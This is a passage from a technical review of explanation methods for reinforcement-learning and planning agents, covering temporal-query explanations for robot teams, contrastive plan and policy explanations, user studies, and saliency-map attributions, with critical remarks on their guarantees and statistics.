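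Only six participants proposed a specific alternative of their own when asked what they would try next, so most people probably need to see the other paths before they can consider them. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed the result of every path, whereas Atlas usually has only its agent's reason for deferring a direction, not a result. The alternatives in the November study also came from human experts, so they were known to be sensible.

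In Atlas, the agent writes the alternatives itself. When it chooses what to focus on, its instructions are to list two or three deferred options, unless only one path is plausible, and to explain why its choice serves the goal better than the runner-up. Some of the 22 deferred options in an average run may therefore exist because of these instructions. Participants could truthfully report knowing why the agent had made a choice when they knew only the reason it had written down. A planner's named meal comes from the search that selected the action, but nobody has checked whether the reasons on Atlas's tree affected the agent's decisions.

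## Explaining why a requested sequence of tasks is not carried out

A user who knows an agent's subgoals may still wonder why it doesn't reach them in a different order. When several agents share the work, they may also wonder why a particular agent doesn't do a particular task. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) presents a method for answering such questions about teams of trained agents. For example, a user might ask why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone.

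The user's request, which the paper calls a temporal query, lists tasks in order and the agents that should complete each one. The agents may do unlisted tasks at any time. The method checks whether the team ever completes the tasks as requested and, if not, gives a reason for every part of the request that fails. *Bridging the Gap*, by contrast, explains only the first action that fails in a single agent's plan.

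### Summarising what the team does

Suppose two robots have to fetch a key, open a locked door and move a crate that is behind it. A full description of their situation would include, among other things, both robots' positions, and the number of possible descriptions grows exponentially with the number of robots. The method therefore builds a smaller probabilistic model whose states record only which robot has completed which tasks.

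The method builds the model from sample runs of the trained policy. It treats a positive reward as a sign that the robot receiving it has completed a task. Robots that complete a task together all receive a reward at the same step. The probability of moving from one state to another is the share of observed moves from the first state that led to the second.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs, robot 2 fetches the key and opens the door, and both robots then push the crate. In the other 10, robot 1 fetches the key and opens the door before they push the crate together. The summary then has seven states: the start and three more on each path.

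This approach works only if each task has its own reward. In the single-agent locked-door world, only reaching the goal gives a positive reward, so the summary would contain neither the key nor the door.

### Checking the request

A user who doesn't know that the door is locked might ask why robot 2 doesn't open the door first, after which robot 1 could move the crate alone and robot 2 could fetch the key. The method translates this request into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

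P>0 [ ◇( door₂ ∧ ◇( crate₁ ∧ ◇ key₂ ) ) ]

◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". The label door₂ is true when robot 2 has just opened the door, and crate₁ is true when robot 1 has just moved the crate alone. The whole formula means there is some chance that robot 2 opens the door, robot 1 later moves the crate alone, and robot 2 then fetches the key.

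A model checker, a program that searches a model exhaustively, then looks for a path through the summary that makes the formula true. This example has no such path because both paths start with the key.

The agents might still do what the user asked in runs that the sample missed, so the method samples more runs before ruling this out. It scores each state in the summary by how many of the requested tasks the agents have completed in the right order, and gives the lowest possible score to states where they have already broken the order. Starting with the highest-scoring states, and among those the least sampled, it runs the policy onwards in what are called guided rollouts and adds the results to the summary. If the model checker still finds no suitable path, the method looks for reasons.

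### Finding the reasons and an alternative

The method takes the first part of the request that fails and compares the states in which the agents have just completed that task with all other states. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, produces a short description of what sets those states apart. If there are several alternatives, the method chooses the one closest to the request. It then uses this alternative to correct the request and checks the request again.

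| Request | First failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 opens the door, robot 1 moves the crate, robot 2 fetches the key | Opening the door | The robots must fetch the key before opening the door |
| Robot 2 fetches the key, robot 2 opens the door, robot 1 moves the crate | Moving the crate | Robot 1 needs robot 2's help |
| Robot 2 fetches the key, robot 2 opens the door, both move the crate | None | |

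In the first row, the summary contains two ways to open the door, one for each robot. The request names robot 2, so the method chooses the path on which robot 2 has fetched the key. The last row is a feasible alternative that keeps as much of the request as possible. The algorithm returns only the two reasons, but a system could easily show the user this alternative too. If no sample contains a requested task, the method reports this and drops the task from the request.

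### What the guarantee covers

Boggess and colleagues state that any request the method reports as feasible is feasible, and that its explanations for all other requests are correct and complete, but their proof supports a weaker claim.

When the answer is yes, they argue that the policy must be able to produce the whole path because it produced every step in at least one sample. But the steps may come from different runs. Suppose the building also contains a coin. In some runs, robot 1 collects the coin, robot 2 fetches the key, and robot 2's battery then runs out. In others, robot 2 fetches the key first, robot 1 collects the coin, and robot 2 still has enough power to open the door. The summary records which tasks each robot has done but not the battery level, so both kinds of run reach the same state once the robots have the coin and the key. The summary therefore contains the path "coin,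 key, door", which the robots can never complete. The proof would hold if the summary's states included everything that affects what happens next. Otherwise, confirming a yes requires finding a single run that contains the whole sequence.

A yes answer also means only that the probability of the team following the requested order is above zero. If the team follows it once in a thousand runs, the user learns that the order is possible but still doesn't know why the team almost never follows it.

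The method's answer that the agents will not complete a requested sequence depends on how much it has sampled and, according to the paper, is correct only with high probability. The experiments used ten guided rollouts of up to 50 steps each. If the agents continue as requested in 1% of attempts, ten rollouts would miss this about 90% of the time, even if all ten began in the right state.

The explanations are complete in that the method continues until it has corrected or removed every part of the request that fails in the summary, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones. If the door had never been locked but the robots always fetched the key first out of habit, the samples would look the same, and the explanation would still be that they "must" fetch it. *Bridging the Gap* could rule out the key as a requirement by sampling a state in which a robot opens the door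 without it. Boggess and colleagues sample only from the policy, so their samples are evidence of what this team of robots does, even though the words "must" and "cannot" suggest a fact about the task.

### Running times and the user study

The researchers tested the method in four simulated settings with two to nine agents. In each configuration they timed one feasible and one infeasible request. The table gives the largest configuration of each setting, where the infeasible request had three failures.

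| Setting | Agents | Tasks | States in summary | Feasible request (seconds) | Infeasible request (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 | 89.8 |
| Collecting food | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 | 85.2 |
| Opening doors with pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 | 126.8 |

Nine agents and five tasks give 45 yes-or-no facts, which could combine in about 35 trillion ways. The summary had only 132 states because a trained team keeps reaching the same ones. Infeasible requests took longer because they required extra rollouts and a search for reasons, and the slowest took about two minutes.

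In the user study, 88 people saw the team's plan, an alternative that would fail and an explanation of why. They then judged whether a third plan was feasible. Each person answered four questions with the new explanations and four with a version of the *Bridging the Gap* method that the researchers adapted for teams. On average, they got 3.1 out of 4 right with the new explanations and 0.6 with the adapted ones.

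The study measured what people could do, but the comparison was lopsided because the adapted method explained only the first failure and sometimes missed that a task needed two robots. In the paper's example, nobody could have worked out the answer from the adapted method's explanation. Half of the questions involved only one failure, so a score of 0.6 means that people usually got even these wrong. The study shows that leaving out a cause of failure hurts people's predictions, but not that temporal logic produces better explanations than another method that covers every failure.

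Participants barely noticed the omissions, and their ratings of the explanations' completeness did not differ significantly, probably because they didn't know how many failures there were. The paper reports significant differences for understanding, satisfaction, detail and knowing how to answer. However, the test statistics for understanding and detail (Z = −1.6 for both) correspond to a two-sided p of about 0.11, so the evidence for those two is weaker than reported.

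### When the order of tasks is uncertain

The 2023 method assumes a single policy that sees everything and controls the whole team. But in many teams, each agent sees only its own surroundings and acts without a shared clock, so there may be no record of which of two agents finished first. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) therefore draw a diagram of each run that includes only the orderings the records establish. Their explanations use "must" for a condition that came first and "may" for one whose order is unknown. If a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, the answer could be that task B may need to be completed.

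In a study with 21 people, these explanations led to significantly more correct predictions, including on "why not" questions, than a method that listed only definite conditions. But marking conditions as uncertain can leave few definite ones. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, explanations of when agents do a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no definite ones.

### Setting the requested plan beside the original

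*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* handles similar requests for planning programs. The user's question becomes a constraint, and the same planner solves the problem with that constraint added. The system then shows the new plan next to the old one and highlights the differences and costs. The user can then add further constraints.

The researchers first asked 15 people to question plans from three scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why". The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a certain action. Only ten questions were about the order of two actions.

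In the paper's main example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets to shelves. In the best plan, which takes 20.0 minutes, Jerry delivers pallet 1 and then pallet 2. A user asks why Jerry doesn't deliver pallet 2 first. The planner returns a plan that takes 27.5 minutes, which suggests that the requested order adds 7.5 minutes.

But in the new plan, Jerry delivers only pallet 2, and Tom delivers pallet 1. This plan satisfies the constraint that Jerry may deliver pallet 1 only after pallet 2, because Jerry never delivers pallet 1. The paper notes that the user could add another constraint to require both deliveries. Its answer to a different question includes a plan in which Tom delivers pallet 2 and Jerry then delivers pallet 1, which takes only 23.5 minutes. A user who cared about the order of the pallets, but not which robot carried them, would therefore overestimate how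 much time the change adds.

The same loophole affects formulas used to specify or check a learned policy. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever triggers a certain event, later perform a reset. The agent can trigger the event and then perform the reset, or never trigger the event at all. Both paths reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the formula, so a user who knows only that the formula was satisfied can't tell which path the agent took.

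Comparing plans also requires the planner to find good ones. The researchers tested 840 randomly generated constraints on standard planning problems, usually with a three-minute limit. The planner found no solution for 86 of them, although it hadn't proved any of these impossible. On some of the harder problems, adding a constraint led to a better plan than the original because it happened to steer the search away from poor options. A difference in quality between the two plans can therefore reflect the planner's search as well as the user's request.

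If a request makes the task impossible, the method has no second plan to show and doesn't explain why the task can't be done. In one example, the user wants Tom to load a pallet instead of preparing a shelf. Both robots then hold pallets with no shelf ready, and neither can prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet. The researchers worked out this reason themselves. Boggess and colleagues try to explain this kind of failure automatically, but their method doesn't compare the costs of two feasible plans.

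Twenty people tried the planning system, ten with the highlighted comparison and ten with only the two plans side by side. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The study didn't test their understanding. The highlighted comparison showed what changed but left people to work out the cause, and several of them wanted more reasons, such as why the planner had chosen a specific action.

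### Goals that cannot be met together

Sometimes a request can't be carried out because it conflicts with another of the user's goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, March 2026) uses conversation with a language model to explain such conflicts. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening.

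A planning algorithm finds minimal conflicts and minimal corrections. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists if any one of them is dropped. Here the conflict is between dinner and the match. A minimal correction is a smallest set of goals to drop so that the rest become possible, which here is either dinner or the match. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time for dinner, the answer is to cancel the match.

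The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, identifies the type of question and the goals involved, passes them to the algorithm and puts the result into words, but does not do the planning. It can also suggest questions and answer follow-ups. The framework can translate typed requests, such as never taking the children shopping, into temporal logic, but the researchers disabled this in the study so that everyone worked on the same problem.

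In the study, 131 participants planned a family's afternoon. They had 15 minutes to find a workable set of goals worth as many points as possible, choosing from 19 goals worth between 1 and 3 points each. The task had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. One group chose from fixed questions and received template answers, and the other used the language model.

| | Templates | Language model |
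|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average points (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Neither group did significantly better at the task. The spread of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 1.8 points for the language model's advantage, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task. But the language-model group rated the explanations significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions, but one question could cover many goals, and their questions led to an average of about 42 queries to the algorithm.

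People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that conversation may help those who engage with it most. But participants chose how many questions to ask, so more motivated people may have both asked more and scored higher.

The study compared two ways of delivering the same information. It had no group without explanations because an earlier experiment had found that explaining goal conflicts helped. The language model can also introduce errors. In a manual check of 100 questions, it identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its final answers accurately summarised the conflicts, so an answer could be wrong even when the algorithm's result was right.

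## Describing a policy by its differences from a familiar one

A user may already know a whole policy that resembles the agent's, such as the usual treatment for a disease or the previous version of the software. An explanation could then cover only the states where the agent acts differently. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether people find this easier to use than a complete explanation. They found no case where it helped significantly and several where it slowed people down.

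Suppose a user knows an older version of the agent at the locked door. Both versions behave the same way except in the mud, where the old one turns back for the key and the new one carries on through the gap. A complete explanation of the new version needs three rules. In the mud, it carries on through the gap. Elsewhere, it fetches the key if it doesn't have it, and otherwise goes through the door to the goal. A contrastive explanation needs only two rules. In the mud, the new version carries on through the gap, and elsewhere it does the same as the old one. This shorter explanation only helps a user who remembers what the old version did.

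### Two trees for the same policy

Narayanan and colleagues define a complete explanation as a readable function that gives the agent's action in every state S:

e_complete(S) = π(S)

A contrastive explanation also refers to a familiar policy, π_c:

e_contrastive(S, π_c) = π(S) if π(S) ≠ π_c(S), and "same as contrast" otherwise

In the experiment, both functions were decision trees for moving around a maze of 20 by 20 cells. The reader answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's position and adjacent walls until they reach a leaf, which gives either an action or the instruction to do the same as Alice. Alice is a fictional player whose policy participants had to memorise. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if a wall blocks that move.

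A contrastive tree can be longer than a complete one. The complete tree for an agent that always tries to move up has a single leaf. If we ignore walls, its contrastive tree needs two, one for the cells where Alice also moves up and one for the rest. The tree has to separate these cells even though the agreement with Alice is a coincidence.

The researchers therefore tested all four combinations of small and large trees. Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, while large ones had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination with each type of explanation. In each question, they saw a tree and a marked cell and predicted what the agent would do there. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second. Because most answers were right, the main measure was response time relative to each person's average.

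The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing to answer the practice questions correctly within two attempts. The results therefore come from people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete | 86% | 80% |
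| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p < 0.01) | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

For two large trees, the main text gives p = 0.0074 and the appendix gives p = 0.000074, both with t = −4.33. With about 50 pairs of answers, that value of t corresponds to the p-value in the appendix. The difference is significant with either p-value.

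Contrast should have helped most in the last row. The large trees had about twice as many leaves as the small ones, so halving the length of the contrastive tree seems only to have offset the disadvantage it had at equal length. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval that extends to about a third of a standard deviation in favour of the shorter contrastive tree, so a large saving in time is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

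None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real difference. In the last row, judging by the reported test, six people were right only with the contrastive tree and two only with the complete one. Eight people are too few to tell whether the contrastive tree's higher score was due to chance.

### Why contrast was slower

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort. Participants did remember the policy, as 98% correctly answered a question about it halfway through. But after reading "same as Alice", they still had to apply her rule to the marked cell.

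This may not be the whole reason. Half of the contrastive questions led to a leaf that gave the action directly, and the rest required Alice's rule. A test in the appendix labelled "contrast reference impact" found no significant difference (p = 0.60). If it compares these two groups, as its label suggests, then applying the rule wasn't the main thing slowing people down. People took significantly longer with large contrastive trees than with small ones, but the difference between large and small complete trees wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Contrastive trees may have been harder to follow because their branches depend on two policies at once.

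The policies also limit what the study can show. They were random combinations of thresholds and actions, such as moving left in one part of the maze and down in another, with no goal or reward. With a real agent, readers could use its purpose to fill in details or remember the explanation. The overlap with Alice was also arbitrary. A new version of an agent might behave like the old one in nearly every state, which would make the contrastive tree far less than half as long as the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive trees may do better when compared with complete trees that are too large to understand, but they kept their trees small enough to fit on a screen.

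Memorising the contrast just before the test also differs from knowing a policy from experience. A doctor who has used the same guidelines for years may recall them with little effort. But Alice's policy fitted into two short sentences, and few people could state their own way of driving or treating patients so precisely, so "same as you would do" might be harder to apply than "same as Alice".

Finally, both kinds of tree describe what the agent does but not why. They described the policies accurately, matching them in at least 99% of test states. But a contrastive tree for the agent at the locked door could show that it goes to the key where the user would go to the gap, and not include the mud at all. The study therefore tested whether contrast shortens a description, not whether it answers a why-question.

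### Showing where two agents disagree

Contrast did better in an experiment where people had to choose between two agents. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compared two ways of summarising an agent's behaviour in short videos. The older method, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a separate video for each agent from the states where its best action has a much higher Q-value than its second-best. Two good agents may do the same thing in those states, so their videos can look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

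The new method, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and asks the other in every state what it would do. When they choose different actions, the second agent follows its own policy for a few steps in a copy of the simulation, then returns to the state where they parted. The method ranks these disagreements by comparing the two states in which the agents end up:

importance = |V(last state of agent 1) − V(last state of agent 2)|

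V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, scaled so that agents with different reward ranges count equally. The five highest-ranked disagreements that don't overlap too much go into a video showing both agents at once.

This ranking leaves out whatever happens before the last state. Suppose one agent fetches the key and another always goes round by the gap. After five moves, the first has 6 moves left and expects a further return of 14. The second has already crossed the mud, has 4 moves left and expects 16. These values put the second agent ahead, although its whole route returns 5 and the first agent's returns 9. The video would show the mud if the method selected this disagreement, but the disagreement could rank too low to be selected because the ranking doesn't count penalties already received.

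Amitai and Amir tested the videos on 74 people, using three agents that played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the others averaged 55,000 and 50,000. Participants watched videos of two agents and tried to pick the better player. They were right significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS for all three pairs. The reported effect sizes, which for right-or-wrong answers equal the difference in success rates, were 49 percentage points for each pair with the best agent and 24 for the two weaker agents (p = 0.018).

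This gap may be partly due to an unlucky clip. The HIGHLIGHTS video of the best agent showed it jumping back and forth between logs, which some participants took for indecision. Each video had only five clips, so a single one can matter a great deal.

A second experiment gave weaker results. Forty-five people watched agents driving on a simulated highway and judged which agent showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents (p = 0.014), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). The DISAGREEMENTS clips showed an agent speeding along an empty lane, which made it seem to give less priority to keeping its distance than it did. Most participants found the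 two methods equally helpful.

### Judging whether an update helped

The Frogger videos differed in two ways. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents in the same situation, and it selected situations in which they behaved differently. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, separated these two differences in an experiment with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and corrected the actions they disagreed with. The system then chose, from several pre-trained policies, the one that best matched the corrections. Participants had been told that updates could make the agent worse, and most could accept or reject the new policy after each of five rounds.

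One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, another saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In that group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average over 18 boards. At least 9% of updates therefore improved the score on the corrected board without improving the average.

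| | Corrected board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial updates judged correctly, for the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates judged correctly, across all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw only the corrected board accepted 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The demonstration was accurate, but it showed only the situation where the agent was most likely to have improved. Overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference judged updates significantly more accurately than those who saw a random board. The usefulness of comparing two policies therefore depends on which situation is shown.

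The group with the largest differences also ended up with the best agents, which averaged 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them. People who saw the corrected board reported a better understanding of how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they were worse at noticing when that feedback had done harm.

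The published p-values are probably too small. The main test's statistic is larger than a comparison of individual people could produce, so the test counts every round as a separate observation. But one person's five answers are unlikely to be independent. This may not matter much for harmful updates, where the gap is a large 31 percentage points.

A bigger limitation is that the system selected the board using the same true scores that the researchers used to grade participants' choices. A system with access to those scores could tell the user which policy was better. In practice, it would have to estimate what the user wants. The board with the largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gained 1 point on each of 17 boards and lost 10 on the remaining one, it would be an improvement on average, but the demonstration would show the loss.

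### Contrast as a filter on reasons

The trees and videos show what an agent does differently, but not why. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses contrast to explain an agent's reasons. Developers program BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents with an explicit tree of goals and ways to achieve them. At each branch, the agent chooses based on its preferences and the conditions it believes to be true. The explanation comes from the same tree as the action, so it can be faithful by design, like the restaurant assistant's.

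In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts. The agent wants kitchen coffee, has its own card, knows that a colleague's card is available, and knows that Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, is out. It also prefers its own card to the colleague's, and kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why it didn't take the colleague's card, the method keeps only the two parts that help explain that choice: the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

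Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing with them, so the reduction increased with the complexity of the full explanation. The reduction was much larger than in the maze study, and readers don't need to remember another policy to understand the shorter explanation.

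The benefits for people were less consistent. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Each person received either full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanations. Median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

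The contrastive explanations left out statements from the full explanations that were repetitive or didn't fit the situation, which may account for part of their advantage. One full explanation included both "I have not collected the ingredients" and "I have not collected everything I need". In two of the drone scenarios, the full explanation referred to guiding a rescuer, although the drone was delivering supplies.

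Every system in the study also behaved correctly, so more trust was appropriate, but the study can't show whether contrastive explanations help people notice mistakes. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to the short and long trust questions were inconsistent, which is risky when trust is one of the main outcomes.

When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the last two. A mismatched foil may explain some of these differences. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. This is useful to someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment would need to know that the first side was ready, which was only in the full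 explanation. In another scenario, the drone interrupts its work to head for a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation is that it isn't at the station yet, which explains why it is moving instead of charging. Most people would probably wonder why it had stopped helping the rescuer, and the low battery was only in the full explanation.

### When contrast saves effort

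Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, but that also takes effort. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* compares this with predicting the foil. In its experiment, 628 people chose suitable exercises for fictional clients, most of them with advice from an AI system. Some read all the reasons for the system's choice, while others read why it was better than the predicted foil, the exercise most people would pick. Those who read the comparison later chose better without the system, and were about as accurate with its help. Comparing the system's choice with each person's initial answer produced no significant difference in learning, but it left people feeling less competent and less in control than the predicted foil did. A random foil did somewhat worse than a predicted one, though not significantly (p = 0.09).

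In that experiment, the screen showed the foil next to the reasons for rejecting it, and the videos showed both agents. Participants in the maze study had to remember one of the two policies they were comparing. That difference could explain much of the disagreement between the studies, although they also used different tasks. Repeating the maze experiment with Alice's policy printed beside the tree would test this directly.

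The usefulness of a contrastive explanation also depends on the reader's task. Someone choosing between two agents, or deciding whether to accept an update, needs to know only where the policies differ, so leaving out the shared behaviour saves time and loses little. Someone predicting what an agent will do in any given state needs to know the shared behaviour as well. A contrastive explanation then saves effort only if the reader already knows that behaviour well and the shared behaviour makes up enough of the policy that omitting it makes the explanation much shorter. A reader new to the locked-door world would spend longer learning the old agent's policy to understand the new one than reading the three rules of the complete explanation.

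## Saliency maps and feature attributions, and how well they describe the agent

Comparing two policies shows where their behavior differs, but not which parts of the screen each agent uses to decide. The agent that fetches the key and the agent that only visits the key's corner take the same route, so comparing either with plan A or plan B gives the same result. A feature attribution could in principle tell them apart, because hiding the key should change the first agent's choice but not the second's. Researchers have often used saliency maps to claim that an agent relies on a particular feature, but they have tested few of these claims.

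### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Their method blurs one small patch of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. If I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

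M is a mask with high values around the chosen point and values near 0 further away, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The score of the patch is

S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here π_u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The method scores a patch as half the sum of the squared changes in these numbers. It repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 patches for an image of 80 by 80 pixels, and colours the patches by their scores. It makes a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the state's value. Blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain, whereas covering a patch with a grey square would add new edges.

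In Pong, the saliency map for a strong agent highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, even as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But the network had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. The agent may have relied on the ball's position and speed in those earlier frames, in which case blurring the current frame would hardly change its policy. In a preliminary test, weakening the memory by 1% changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the explanation that the agent relied on memory, although the researchers note that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

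### Scoring only the chosen action

The score S counts changes to every action, including those the agent didn't take. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show why this is a problem with a chess position in which a bishop move traps two enemy pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so older saliency maps highlight it. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two measures. The first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

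P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

If â is the chosen action and s′ is the altered state, the drop in its share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). The second measure leaves out â and calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two sets of shares, which is 0 if they are the same and grows as they move apart. SARFA turns D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), and takes the harmonic mean of the two measures:

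S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is therefore low if either Δp or K is low.

Suppose the agent in the locked-door world can take its first step towards the key, the gap or the door, each in a different direction. The step towards the door is worth 7, like the one towards the gap, because the agent would turn back for the key. Suppose also that a sign shows the reward for reaching the goal, and that the agent expects 15 instead of 20 if it can't see the sign. The table gives the Q-values a perfectly trained agent would have after each change if it treated hidden mud as dry ground and a hidden lock as an open door. The blur score comes from applying the formula from Greydanus and colleagues to these Q-values.

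| Hidden | Key | Gap | Door | Blur score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 7 | 7 | | | | |
| Key | 3 | 5 | 3 | 28 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mud | 9 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Lock | 11 | 11 | 13 | 28 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Sign | 4 | 2 | 2 | 37.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding the key lowers the share of the step towards it from 0.79 to 0.11, so Δp is 0.68. The other two actions split the remainder equally before, and 0.88 to 0.12 afterwards. This makes D 0.33 and K 0.75, which gives a SARFA score of 0.71. The blur score is highest for the sign, even though hiding it lowers all three Q-values by 5 and leaves the agent's choice unchanged. SARFA correctly gives the sign a score of 0.

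However, SARFA gives the key, the mud and the lock the same score, so its map doesn't single out the lock for a user thinking of plan A or the mud for a user thinking of plan B. Its second measure is meant to lower the scores of features that change only the value of other actions. The mud is one of these, since hiding it leaves the value of the step towards the key at 9 but raises the value of the step towards the gap from 7 to 11. A stricter version of SARFA would therefore be more likely to omit the mud, even though the mud is the correct answer to a question about plan B.

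The scores also depend on the units of the reward. Dividing every reward by 10 would leave the agent's policy unchanged, but the key's score would fall from 0.71 to 0.13.

To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA separated marked from unmarked pieces with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and its maps also helped other players solve puzzles. But agreement with experts is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful to how the agent chooses its moves. Also, in most of the chess tests, SARFA was explaining Stockfish, a search program that the researchers did not train by reinforcement learning.

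Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing things can't show that an absence matters. In the locked-door world, the method could not highlight the gap, because the gap is a missing piece of wall. The method also changes one feature at a time. If two keys lay side by side, removing either one alone would make no difference, so neither would get a high score.

### Testing what people conclude from the maps

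A saliency map contains only scores, and a person has to interpret them to make a claim about the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for such claims and found 46, in 11 of them. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three included further evidence. In one of these, the maps suggested that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest hadn't learned to surface for air, and the researchers watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Eight of the other claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including their claims about Pong. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

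Atrey and colleagues made claims testable by putting them in a standard form, in which certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then altered the objects and checked whether the saliency changed as the claim implied. Blurring can create images that the game would never produce, so they used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game itself. For example, they could move an enemy and the game would draw the new screen. They tested three claims, using saliency maps based on blurring, gradients and masking whole objects.

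The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often make a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce behind it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlighting weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

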